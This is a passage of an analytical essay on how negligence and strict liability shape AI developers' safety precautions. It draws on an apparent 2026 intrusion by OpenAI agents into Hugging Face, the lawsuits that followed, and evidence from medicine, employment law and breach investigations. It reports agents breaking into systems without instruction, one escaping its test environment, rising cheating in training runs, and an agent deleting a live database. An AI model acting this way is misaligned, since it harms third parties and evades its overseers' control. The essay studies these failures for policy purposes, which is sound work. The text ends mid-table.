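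The anti-hacking claim also changes which precautions matter. LASST does not have to prove what a reasonably careful developer would have done, but it has to attribute an intentional act to OpenAI even though the agents acted without its instruction. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were running without proper safeguards. The May and June warnings would be important evidence of that knowledge. The depth of propensity testing would matter much less, since a company that tested too little might have known less about the danger.

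LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and requiring changes to what it calls unsafe development practices. The Pulse of NH and California Political Review mention no allegation about a particular network barrier, propensity test or training method. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and no answer in court or ruling is publicly known.

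### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General brought a broader case in the same court on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, meaning interference with a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants court orders and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It does not plead negligence either, but its nuisance claim requires a similar comparison, because the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

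The state's reported allegations cover more of the table. California claims that OpenAI tested its models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, though it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Press accounts mention a general allegation of unsafe training but don't identify a specific training change that OpenAI should have made.

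One allegation concerns a precaution that a court could easily verify. On 20 September, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its test environment. The state says that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. Logs should establish the times of detection and intervention. The court could compare the delay with the 30-minute rule for severe alerts in OpenAI's August report, which predates the event. If OpenAI replied that the rule did not apply to this alert, the court would have to decide whether it did.

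OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem and that the state is singling it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. No court had ruled on the state's claims by 17 November.

### The same attack without the reports

If neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators had published anything, Hugging Face would still have had good evidence of the break-in. It might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI, because its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. But it could not have shown from its own records that OpenAI staff let a run continue on 27 June, or that they restarted testing two days after finding a serious compromise. At the start of a lawsuit, all eight precautions would have been graded "inferred only".

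Discovery could restore the grades of the first six precautions in the table if the relevant records survived and the plaintiff could afford to search them. Settings histories would show the shared login and the network barriers, test files would show the tasks and instructions, and deployment records would show what the monitors covered. Incident tickets would give the dates of the alerts and the restart. Public disclosure of the attack made these records more likely to survive. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general demanded in early August that OpenAI keep everything related to the intrusion.

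The last two precautions would still be graded "inferred only", and the plaintiff would know much less about them. OpenAI found the increase in cheating by searching millions of old runs after it knew what to look for. The plaintiff might get the raw records in discovery, but an expert would have to repeat that search without knowing which behaviour mattered. If OpenAI had instead kept its analysis in a report prepared for its lawyers, privilege might have protected the analysis itself. After the attack, the company hired outside experts to help its lawyers, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

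## What negligence gives a developer reason to do

A developer chooses most of its precautions long before anyone sues, based partly on what it expects a court to find out and what it would then have to pay. A numerical example shows how a self-interested developer could take one worthwhile precaution and skip a better one.

### One developer and two precautions

Suppose a developer plans to release an agent that would cause $20 million of expected harm a year, all of it to strangers. Precaution V is verifiable, like a permission limit. It costs $1 million a year and cuts the expected harm by $5 million. Precaution U is unverifiable, like months of inventive propensity testing. It costs $2 million a year and cuts the expected harm by $8 million. Each works equally well with or without the other. Both satisfy the Hand formula, but U is more valuable because it saves a net $6 million a year,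 compared with $4 million for V.

The table gives yearly figures in millions of dollars. The last column shows them if the court checks only for V and holds a developer without V liable for all the harm that occurs.

| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Expected harm remaining | Total, which the developer pays under strict liability | What the developer pays under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
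| None | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| V only | 1 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| U only | 2 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| V and U | 3 | 7 | 10 | 3 |

Under strict liability the developer takes both precautions, because that gives the lowest total cost, $10 million. Under negligence it takes only V and pays $1 million, because adding U would cost it $2 million and save it nothing. Victims bear the remaining $15 million of expected harm, so the total cost to society is $16 million.

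### How much detection is enough

This result assumes that a court never discovers that U is missing. Suppose instead that it does so with probability q, where q covers every step from the victim's decision to sue to the jury's verdict. A developer that has V but not U then expects to pay q × $15 million in damages. Taking U costs $2 million, so U is worth taking when

q > 2/15, or about 13%.

If the developer owes only the $8 million of harm that U would have prevented, the threshold is 2/8, or 25%. Either way, a fairly modest chance of detection can be enough to make the developer take U. For example, a developer that expects a one-in-seven chance of being caught and paying for all the remaining harm would take it.

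In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) mostly assumes that a negligent defendant owes damages for all the harm, because courts often know too little to work out what would have happened with due care. The ordinary rule on causation could produce the same result here. U would have prevented 8/15 of the remaining harm, or 53%. If the accidents are all alike and nothing reveals which ones U would have stopped, a court would find in every case that U would more likely than not have prevented the accident, and the developer would owe the full $15 million.

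But if U cut the harm by $7 million, the figure would be 47% and the developer would owe nothing. It would then have no reason to take U, even if detection were certain, although U saves society $5 million after its cost. Shavell points out that any such cut-off distorts incentives, and describes an alternative in which the defendant pays damages in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. Under that rule, the developer in the original example would pay 8/15 of $15 million, or $8 million, and the threshold for q would be 25%.

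V would have prevented only a quarter of the original $20 million. Because a permission limit blocks some actions and allows others, a court can tell from records which accidents V would have stopped. Even if a developer that skipped V owed damages only for those accidents, it would expect to pay $5 million, compared with the $1 million it saved by leaving V out.

#### When detection falls short

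A 13% chance is harder to reach than it sounds, because every step has to succeed. Suppose victims trace half the harm to the developer and sue, discovery produces the test records in 60% of those suits, and juries find the testing inadequate in 40% of the cases where it does. Then q is 12%, and the developer skips U. If 60% of the harm led to a suit instead, q would be 14.4% and the developer would take U.

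The thresholds also rise with the cost of the precaution. At $6 million, U would still be worth its cost. But if the developer owed damages for all the remaining harm, it would have reason to take U only if it expected detection at least 40% of the time. If it owed damages only for the harm U would have prevented, that threshold would be 75%.

Precautions that come in degrees are harder still to encourage. Suppose U consists of four months of testing at $500,000 a month. The first month prevents $3.5 million of expected harm, the second $2.5 million, the third $1.3 million and the fourth $0.7 million. If the developer has a 25% chance of paying for the harm each missing month would have prevented, it stops testing after two months, because the third would save it only $325,000 in expected damages. The fourth month would be worthwhile only if that chance exceeded 71%, yet a court is less likely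 to notice one missing month than four. This fits Shavell's remark that an injurer who merely might go unpoliced often has too little incentive rather than none.

Courts could compensate for low detection with higher damages. Shavell shows that if a defendant who should pay does so only with probability q, dividing the damages by q restores the full incentive. At 10% detection, a developer that was caught would pay ten times the harm. American courts could do this only through punitive damages, which they generally reserve for outrageous conduct. The Supreme Court has also said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages will be constitutional.

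### When courts blame careful developers

Courts can also wrongly find a careful developer negligent. Suppose the developer has taken both V and U, leaving $7 million of expected harm, but a court would find it negligent 30% of the time. It could add precaution W, another layer of approval prompts, which costs $1.5 million and cuts the expected harm by only $1 million. A strictly liable developer would skip W. But if W impresses juries and lowers the chance of a wrong verdict to 5%, it cuts expected damages under negligence from $2.1 million (30% of $7 million) to $0.3 million (5% of $6 million). The developer would then have reason to add W, because it would save $1.8 million in expected damages by spending $1.5 million.

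John Calfee and Richard Craswell analysed this kind of over-compliance in the 1980s. Shavell explains that it occurs when a court's errors are usually small, because a little extra care then greatly reduces the chance of being found negligent. A developer may also take excessive precautions if it knows that courts will demand them. It would spend up to $7 million on a useless precaution to avoid $7 million of expected damages. If the precaution cost more than that, the developer would accept liability for every accident and take only V and U, as it would under strict liability.

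A developer worried about mistaken verdicts has little reason to take extra precautions that a court cannot see, because the court will give no credit for them. It has more reason to add permission prompts, policies and test reports. Some of these may do harm. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, refused fewer dangerous commands as they handled more permission requests.

Ramakrishnan accepts that mistakes and legal costs could make developers too cautious under negligence. He answers that judges can dismiss weak claims early by ruling that the defendant owed no duty or that no reasonable jury could find a breach. That would protect developers from some wrong verdicts, but a judge who dismisses a claim before discovery loses the chance to learn whether U was missing.

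### Rewarding the measured task

In the example, spending on V does not reduce spending on U. In a 1991 article, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when tasks compete for the same person's attention, rewarding the task an employer can measure may draw effort away from the one it cannot. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, for instance, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

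The same could happen inside a developer that cannot quickly hire more safety engineers. Suppose it has twelve. Each engineer who works on permission limits and records prevents $100,000 of expected harm a year, and each who works on propensity testing prevents $300,000. To protect its reputation, the developer assigns six to each task, which prevents $2.4 million of expected harm a year. If it then moves four people from testing to limits and records because it might be sued, the team prevents only $1.6 million. The precautions a court can inspect have improved, but expected harm has risen by $800,000 a year.

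This is worse than the V and U example, where negligence fails to encourage U but never discourages it. Holmström and Milgrom's theory suggests weakening the reward for the measured task or giving the two tasks to different people. Courts can hardly ignore a missing permission limit just to encourage better testing, but a developer could give its researchers a separate budget and have other people prepare the compliance records.

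Negligence liability can also help hidden safety work. Good logs make it easier to investigate strange test results, so a developer that improves its logs for legal reasons may find thorough testing cheaper. Whether liability helps or harms hidden work overall depends on how much that work shares tools with the visible precautions and how much it competes with them for staff.

### The case for strict liability

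Shavell and Weil favour strict liability, under which it would not matter whether a court could detect U. Weil notes that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts in negligence cases ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether she should have driven a lighter car. He predicts that they will similarly ask whether an AI company used well-established alignment techniques and safety practices, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all. If he is right, a developer would get little legal credit for a new precaution, even with perfect records of it, until others in the industry had adopted it. Under strict liability, the developer would benefit as soon as the precaution prevented harm.

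Market pressure is a poor substitute for liability when the victims are not customers. Weil argues that dissatisfied users can switch to a competitor, but someone whose identity an agent steals may never have been a customer and so has no business to withdraw. Even customers may reward only the safety they can see. Shavell considers buyers who know the average risk of a type of product but cannot tell one company's risk from another's. A company that took more care could not charge those buyers more, so without liability it would have no financial reason to take that care.

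Strict liability also affects whether the developer releases the agent. Suppose the agent would earn $6 million a year before the cost of precautions and damages, and benefits nobody else. Even with V and U, the precautions and remaining harm would cost $10 million a year, more than the agent is worth. Under strict liability the developer would lose $4 million a year, so it would not release the agent. Under negligence it would release the agent, take V and keep $5 million a year. A court could in principle find the release itself negligent, as Ramakrishnan argues, but it would first have to learn how much harm was likely to remain.

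### Benefits that the developer cannot charge for

The right decision changes if other people gain from the agent without paying for it. Suppose they gain $7 million a year. The total benefit is then $13 million at a cost of $10 million, so the developer should release the agent. Under strict liability, the developer would still expect to lose $4 million, so it would not release the agent.

Ramakrishnan objects to a general rule of strict liability largely because it makes a company bear all the costs of an activity while receiving only part of the benefits. He thinks this problem is especially serious for general-purpose AI models. He notes that Shavell and Weil both respond to it by proposing to keep strict liability and pay the company a subsidy for the benefits that others receive. In the example, a subsidy of $7 million a year would turn the developer's loss into a $3 million profit.

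He doubts that a government could estimate the benefits of so many uses. He also argues that a general subsidy would not correct smaller decisions. Suppose users ask a model about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most benefit from a frank answer, but a few may use it to hurt themselves. A developer that pays for every such injury, and earns nothing extra from the helpful answers, has reason to make the model refuse too often. An annual grant would not change that, because the developer would receive the money whether the model answered or not.

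Under negligence, the developer would be liable only if its decision to let the model answer was unjustified. That is the better rule if the court can tell whether the decision was justified. The court would need to estimate how many people the answers helped and how many they harmed, and those figures may be as hard to establish as how thoroughly a developer tested its model.

The objection is much weaker when an agent plainly malfunctions. Few people benefit from an agent that deletes a live database unasked, so making the developer pay for the deletion is less likely to suppress something useful. Ramakrishnan is himself open to a narrow form of strict products liability for egregious behaviour, though he thinks a malfunction inference within negligence could bring most of the same benefits.

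### Harms too large to pay for

In the example so far, the developer can pay for whatever harm it causes. Suppose instead that it has only $300 million in assets, and that the $20 million of expected harm comes from a 1% chance each year of a $2 billion disaster. V lowers the chance of disaster by 0.25 percentage points, and U lowers it by 0.4 points.

Under strict liability, V saves the developer 0.25% of $300 million, or $750,000, but costs $1 million. U saves it $1.2 million but costs $2 million, so the developer takes neither precaution. Under negligence, a developer without V has a 1% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $3 million, so it spends $1 million on V to remove that risk.

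| Developer's assets | Precautions under strict liability | Precautions under negligence that checks only V |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | Neither | Neither |
| $100 million to $400 million | Neither | V |
| $400 million to $500 million | V | V |
| Over $500 million | V and U | V |

Negligence does better in the second row because a developer that meets the standard avoids the whole loss, whereas under strict liability V only makes the loss less likely. This advantage disappears if a developer without V owes only for disasters that V would have prevented. Skipping V would then carry a 0.25% chance of losing $300 million, and the developer would skip it, as it would under strict liability.

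With V in place, a small chance of detection is also no longer enough to make a developer adopt U. Without U, the developer expects to lose at most 0.75% of $300 million, or $2.25 million. It would spend $2 million on U only if it thought a court would detect the omission at least 89% of the time.

Ramakrishnan gives a larger example, in which a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. Under strict liability the developer would choose the basic regime, which has an expected cost to it of $60 million, including the 1% chance of losing its assets. He says negligence would give it a significant incentive to adopt the better regimes.

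His figures support that claim for the advanced regime but not for the comprehensive one. If courts required the advanced regime, the developer would comply, spending $50 million to avoid a $60 million cost. It would not spend $200 million on the comprehensive regime to avoid a $60 million cost, although that regime would prevent another $800 million of expected harm.

Compulsory liability insurance could help under either rule. Shavell finds that full insurance gives the right incentives if the insurer can observe the precautions and base its premium on them. In the V and U example under strict liability, an insurer that could check both precautions would charge $7 million to a developer that took both and $15 million to one that took only V. If the insurer could check only V, it would charge a developer that took V $15 million whether or not it also took U, so the developer would again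 skip U.

Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's general counsel can argue that following the best practices for testing and safeguards might save the company from ruin. Under strict liability, the counsel has no such argument once the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. But the counsel would presumably argue hardest for precautions she could later prove, which brings back the problem of favouring V over U.

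Liability may even increase the danger after a first disaster. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, and Ramakrishnan worries that it might race to build more advanced AI in the hope of earning enough to survive. Neither rule would remove this danger, but he thinks negligence would reduce it because the developer might still win the first case, and reckless behaviour in the meantime could turn the jury against the developer.

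### Harm that victims cannot trace

Even under strict liability, victims have to prove whose model harmed them, which could affect how a developer releases a model. The developer can keep the model on its own computers and log how customers use it, or publish the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) so that anyone can download and run it. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims may never learn which model was involved.

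Suppose a hosted model would cause $10 million of expected harm, and victims could trace 90% of it to the developer. Publishing the model's weights would raise the expected harm to $15 million, but victims could trace only 40% of it. A strictly liable developer would expect to pay $9 million if it hosted the model and $6 million if it published the weights, so it has a financial reason to choose the more dangerous release.

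Ramakrishnan accepts that a negligence rule creates some of the same temptation, but the developer must also consider whether a court would find the riskier release unreasonable. If it would, the developer can expect to pay $6 million in damages if it publishes the weights and nothing if it hosts the model carefully. A court could easily verify which method the developer used, since the release is public.

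Poor tracing can also make strict liability too weak to induce U. If victims can trace only 22% of the harm, U saves a strictly liable developer $1.76 million (22% of $8 million), which is less than the $2 million it costs. Under negligence, a developer with V but not U could owe $3.3 million (22% of $15 million), so it would take U if courts detected the omission in more than about 61% of the traced cases. Negligence could therefore induce U where strict liability would not, but courts are unlikely to detect the omission that often if the precaution is graded "inferred only".

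### What lawsuits reveal

Negligence suits can also deter carelessness by making it public. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira make this argument in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), which Ramakrishnan cites. Plaintiffs who must prove carelessness have more reason to investigate a company, and customers, investors and regulators can then use what they find. Ramakrishnan also quotes a claim that several studies have found that reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose in court.

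Bad publicity can make up for a low chance of detection. If a court has only a 10% chance of detecting the absence of U, the developer expects to pay $1.5 million in damages and skips U. If exposure would also cost it $6 million in lost business, its expected loss rises to $2.1 million, and U becomes worth taking.

The argument depends on information reaching the public, which confidential settlements and protective orders can prevent. Strict liability would not end investigations into a developer's precautions, because plaintiffs could still seek punitive damages. Negligence probably produces more information about precautions than strict liability does, but how much more depends on how many cases get far enough for the plaintiff to see the company's records.

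### Reasons not to look

A developer's internal findings can help a plaintiff prove both causation and the developer's knowledge of a danger. Ramakrishnan notes that careful investigation can also be proof of reasonable care, but he expects the prospect of lawsuits to discourage some companies from investigating and disclosing risks.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent has a dangerous flaw, and a $200,000 study would show whether it does. The flaw would cause $10 million of expected harm, and a complete fix would cost $3 million. Doing the study, and fixing the flaw if it exists, costs an average of $800,000. If the developer doesn't investigate, the average harm is $2 million, so it should do the study.

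Under negligence, a developer that didn't investigate might face only a 5% chance that a court would find it should have. Its expected damages would then be $100,000, and not investigating would be cheaper. Investigating would be cheaper only if courts faulted the failure to investigate more than 40% of the time. Strict liability gives the developer a stronger reason to investigate in this simple case, because it would expect to pay $2 million if it didn't.

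Strict liability may not give a developer enough reason to investigate when the fix would remove only part of the danger. Suppose the fix leaves $4 million of expected harm, and a jury that learns the developer knew about the remaining danger triples the damages. Investigating now costs a strictly liable developer an average of $3.2 million: $200,000 for the study, plus a 20% chance of paying $3 million for the fix and $12 million in damages. Remaining ignorant still costs an average of $2 million. Without the extra damages, investigating would cost $1.6 million and the developer would do it.

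Ramakrishnan expects strict liability to be at most a partial solution, because evidence that a company knew of a risk can still bring punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish those awards, but he thinks that would have a serious drawback, since ordinary damages alone can give companies too little reason to take care.

Strict liability gives a developer more reason to look for ways to prevent future harm, but it may also discourage the developer from investigating whether its model has already caused harm. A plaintiff who need not prove carelessness can win largely by proving that the model caused her injury, so a study that establishes this link helps her more and costs the company more.

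Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on a developer that injures someone and either fails to discover and disclose the incident or fails to take reasonable steps to do so. This would directly make ignorance more expensive for developers. A court would still have to decide what counts as a reasonable investigation, but it could easily check whether a developer had disclosed an incident the developer knew about.

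### How strongly negligence rewards each precaution

No one has measured these incentives for AI developers, so the ranking below is a judgment. It is based on how likely a court is to discover that a precaution was missing, how easily a plaintiff could prove that the precaution would have prevented her harm, and whether taking the precaution creates evidence against the developer.

| Rank | Precaution | Reason for its place |
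|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tight permission limits | Settings records reveal a missing limit, and an expert can test which actions it would have blocked |
| 2 | Following the company's own written safety rules, such as a required evaluation or a halt after a severe alert | The rule is a benchmark, and dated records can show that staff broke it |
| 3 | Automated checks and live monitoring | Records show whether they were running, and experiments can estimate what they would have caught |
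| 4 | Human approval checkpoints | A missing checkpoint is easy to prove, but a typical approver might have approved the harmful action anyway |
| 5 | More test runs and a wider range of scenarios | Records show what the developer tried, but no accepted standard says how much was enough |
| 6 | Named training measures, such as a penalty for destructive commands | A record may show whether the developer used the measure, but its effect on one accident is hard to prove |
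| 7 | Logs that nobody watches | They help prove other precautions but do not prevent harm, and they may help the plaintiff |
| 8 | Effort in testing, follow-up of odd results, general robustness work and most training choices | The evidence is often the developer's own account |
| 9 | Research into unknown failures | A search that finds nothing is hard to prove, and one that finds something can show that the developer knew of the danger |

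Deployers set many of the permission limits in the first row, but developers choose the defaults and decide which limits a customer can impose. The order, like the grades, can also change depending on which evidence survives.

Under strict liability, a developer that could pay for the harm would rank the same precautions by how much expected damage each prevented, minus its cost. Research into unknown failures might come first or last, depending on what the developer expected to find. Logs that nobody watches would probably stay near the bottom, since they would help victims trace the harm to the developer.

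A developer can also move its own precautions up the table by committing to them in writing. If it promises 30,000 test runs before each release, a court can compare the promise with the run logs, so the precaution moves from the fifth row to the second. A developer that intends to do the work can earn credit for it this way, but one that is unsure whether it will keep the promise has a reason not to write it down.

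## Evidence from medicine, employment law and data security

Doctors, employers and hacked companies have faced lawsuits over their conduct for decades, so their experience can be used to check the predictions about AI developers. If the example of precautions V and U is realistic, the threat of a suit should make people do more of what a court can see, while work that leaves little evidence stays the same or shrinks. Researchers have found some evidence of the first effect in medicine and weaker evidence of the second in data security. In employment law, they studied judges and found that many gave employers credit for having a policy without asking whether it worked.

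### Patients who cannot sue

A doctor who orders a scan mainly to protect herself from a lawsuit is practising *defensive medicine*. A plaintiff can easily name a scan the doctor could have ordered, and the patient's chart shows whether she did. It is much harder to prove how carefully she listened to the patient or thought about an odd symptom.

NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) explains that researchers have struggled to measure defensive medicine because there are few settings in which some patients can sue and similar patients cannot. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found one in the US military's health system. Active-duty service members cannot sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but their family members can, and everyone can sue over care at a civilian hospital.

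Service members and their families differ in age and health, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Frakes and Gruber therefore also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which pushed patients into civilian care. Service members who move to a civilian hospital gain the right to sue, which their families already had. Suppose the move raised spending on families by 8% and spending on service members by 13%. The 8% would reflect general differences between the hospitals, and the right to sue would be the most likely explanation for the extra 5 percentage points.

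Frakes and Gruber estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduces spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. They call this evidence "suggestive". In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they said much of the effect seemed to come from fewer diagnostic tests. The tests they counted were mostly scans and endoscopies, according to their appendix. These leave the kind of record that helps a doctor in court.

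The true effect could be larger than 5%, because doctors at a military hospital treat both groups and may carry habits over from patients who can sue to those who can't. The result for patients' health is harder to interpret, because service members are mostly young and fit, so a small rise in serious complications might not have shown up. The study supports the prediction that liability increases visible care. But Frakes and Gruber did not measure hidden care, such as attention and judgment, so they could not tell whether the threat of a suit makes doctors pay less attention to their patients.

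Other research suggests that liability does make hospitals safer. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zabinski and Black studied five states that capped malpractice damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. After the caps, patient safety in these states gradually worsened compared with states that made no such change, as measured by adverse events in hospital. These events include infections and surgical objects left inside patients, which hospitals prevent largely through repeated work such as cleaning equipment and counting sponges. States that adopted caps may have differed in other ways, but the result is evidence that negligence law also encourages precautions that a chart does not record.

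One possible explanation is that some bad outcomes are themselves good evidence of carelessness. A court can infer negligence from a sponge left inside a patient, much as it could from the falling barrel in *Byrne v. Boadle*, so a hospital has a legal reason to count sponges even if nobody could later prove how carefully it counted. A malfunction inference might give AI developers a similar reason to do hidden safety work, at least where proper care nearly always prevents the failure.

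### Judges and compliance structures

After Congress banned employment discrimination in 1964, employers created grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and formal evaluations, although no discrimination statute explicitly required them. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined how federal judges treated these measures. Discrimination suits differ from negligence suits, but the judge often has to decide something just as hard to observe, such as why a manager fired someone.

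The researchers randomly sampled 1,024 opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students read each one and recorded how the judge had treated 45 types of structure. They counted a judge as *deferring* to a structure if the judge used it as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), for example, a woman said her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy required her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the alleged harasser, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the company without a trial, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

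Trial court judges deferred to at least one structure in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35% by 1999. Appeal court judges in the sample never deferred before 1980, but their rate of deference reached almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same sample to study who won. The last column of the table converts the paper's estimates into a plaintiff's chance of winning at least part of her case after the judge considers one structure. Her chance would otherwise have been 43%, the average in the sample.

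| How the judge treated the structure | Average number per opinion | Plaintiff's chance of at least a partial win |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred to it | 0.40 | 20% |
| Examined it and found it adequate | 0.22 | 19% |
| Examined it and found it inadequate | 0.20 | 98% |

An unexamined policy hurt the plaintiff's case almost as much as one that the judge had examined and approved. Judges deferred to about half of the structures they considered relevant without examining them. When they examined a structure, they found it inadequate nearly half the time. The unexamined structures may have been better on average, since plaintiffs have more reason to attack a bad policy, but probably not all of them worked. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research that found diversity training and several other common measures did little for women and minorities. Hiring and promotion targets did help when someone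 held the employer to them.

Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff lacked clout or when the legal theory required a ruling on something they could not observe. This finding should most worry someone suing an AI developer over shallow testing, because a judge who cannot tell how hard the testers looked for failures may be tempted to rely on the company's having a testing programme and publishing the results.

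The judges may instead have decided for the employer first and then cited its policies to justify the decision. Krieger and colleagues accept that they can't observe a judge's reasoning, but they doubt that after-the-fact justification explains the whole pattern. The pattern held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held in intentional discrimination cases when employers asked for judgment without a trial, a stage at which judges must not draw inferences against the employee.

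The sample omits suits that settled before a judge wrote an opinion, and it ends in 1999, so later judges may behave differently. The researchers did not count a judge as deferring if he gave the structure even minimal scrutiny, so their figures for deference are probably too low.

Some judges did compare a company's written policy with its practice, and the plaintiff in *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986) won as a result. The company said it had refused to promote her because its rule against nepotism barred promoting someone whose spouse worked there. The court found that the company had not applied the rule to many men whose wives were employees, and that the promotion would not have broken the rule anyway.

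### What investigators write down after a breach

When hackers break into a company, it usually hires outside specialists to find out how they did it. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied how the fear of lawsuits affects this work. Lawyers often direct the investigation, hoping that privilege will keep its findings confidential. The security firm CrowdStrike, which OpenAI's lawyers hired after the Hugging Face attack, reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

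Schwarcz and colleagues relied on more than sixty interviews. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion study, reports 69 interviews with 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people in insurance and five others. The interviewees were not a random sample, but they included staff from 70% of the law firms and 65% of the investigation firms that worked with more than two cyber insurers. The researchers sent the lawyers a written summary and asked for corrections.

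Most of those interviewed discouraged investigators from writing formal reports or recommending fixes in writing. Some lawyers who did allow a report suggested changes that obscured the cause of the breach or the steps that could have prevented it. Others limited which employees could see the findings, or insisted on hiring investigators who did not already know the company's systems. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that lawyers often told investigators to avoid "gratuitous language like 'these are the best practices in information security'", which would give a plaintiff a benchmark to measure the company against.

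Learning from an accident is a precaution against the next one, so these interviews are the most direct evidence that fear of liability can reduce hidden care. They don't show how much security suffers, because nobody compared later breaches at companies that received written reports with those at companies that didn't, and an engineer without a written report can still fix a flaw after hearing about it on the phone. Companies also often fail to learn from incidents for reasons unrelated to lawyers. Schwarcz and colleagues add that lawyers may emphasise confidentiality partly to stay in charge of the work.

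Courts have often refused to keep breach reports secret. In 2020 a judge ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs its investigators' report. According to *Privilege Under Pressure*, a review of the cases by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, another court rejected protection in 2021 because the company had used the report for business purposes. A third court, in a case against the company Rutter's, held that a report is protected only if litigation was the main reason for creating it. When Rutter's hired its investigators, it only suspected a breach.

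These rulings help the plaintiffs who get the reports, but they also give other companies more reason not to commission one. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) summarizes the law firm's review and repeats the firm's advice to assume that privilege will not cover communications with investigators. Schwarcz and colleagues would change both incentives by protecting the material investigators produce, whether or not lawyers were involved, while requiring companies to disclose specific evidence about how the breach happened.

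### A hidden defect that a lawsuit exposed

A well-known case illustrates Ramakrishnan's point that plaintiffs' investigations have helped bring about car recalls. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 after the ignition switch of her Chevrolet Cobalt slipped out of position and cut the engine. An engineer working for her family's lawyer compared her switch with a newer one and found that someone had changed the part without changing its part number. Some General Motors employees had known about problems with the switch for years, and the federal regulator had twice decided against a formal investigation. GM settled with the family in 2013, began recalling cars in early 2014 and eventually recalled about 2.6 million.

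A court would normally never hear about a defect like this one, and the recall protected far more people than the family who sued. But a single success does not show how many similar defects lawsuits missed or confidential settlements concealed. The case also gives little support to negligence in particular, because people injured by cars can sue under products liability too.

The family's engineer could compare two switches by taking them apart, but someone harmed by an agent would usually need discovery to compare two versions of its model.

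### What carries over to AI agents

No one has tested these findings on AI companies, so applying them to AI agents requires inference. Some differences between AI companies and the fields studied make the findings more likely to apply, while others make them less likely to.

Machine records are more detailed than medical charts, so negligence liability should distort a developer's choices less than a doctor's where software keeps the records automatically. The data-security interviews suggest a limit to this advantage. Software will keep recording test runs whatever lawyers advise, but someone has to write down why the model failed. A developer worried about lawsuits could therefore have complete logs but no written analysis of them.

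AI developers are also few and large. Most American doctors carry malpractice insurance, which pays much of the cost of a verdict against them. A large developer may have to pay more of its damages itself, so it could respond more strongly to the threat of a suit, for better or worse. It is also less likely than a small company that has been hacked to accept whatever lawyer its insurer recommends. OpenAI published a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack even though it could expect lawsuits. But because so few companies work at the frontier, one cautious legal department could keep an important lesson from much of the industry. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks.

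The question will be hard to settle with data because there are so few companies. Frakes and Gruber could compare large groups of patients with different legal rights, but a researcher comparing five developers could not easily separate the effect of liability from the effects of their other differences.

Defensive medicine depends on doctors knowing which tests a jury will expect. AI development has no settled custom, so developers have much less idea which precautions would protect them in court. This uncertainty might make them less likely to concentrate on a few visible steps, or it might lead them to document everything in case it helps.

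The discrimination cases suggest how a custom could form. Employers adopted grievance procedures and policies, these spread, and judges increasingly treated them as evidence of compliance. Scorecards and other published safety reports could become customary in the same way, with companies choosing what the reports contain and courts later expecting them. Judges have only begun to hear negligence suits against AI developers, so they can still ask how a company ran the tests behind its scorecard. If they routinely accept scorecards without asking, a developer could get most of the legal benefit by copying a competitor's report without matching its testing.

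## Making hidden safety work checkable before any harm

A judge who wants to check how a scorecard was produced needs evidence of the underlying work. Five kinds of safety work leave so little evidence that a court usually has to infer how well a developer did them. The table lists records that could make each kind partly verified. Each would also need a benchmark to become readily verified.

| Safety work | Evidence that would raise its grade | What a court would still have to infer |
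|---|---|---|
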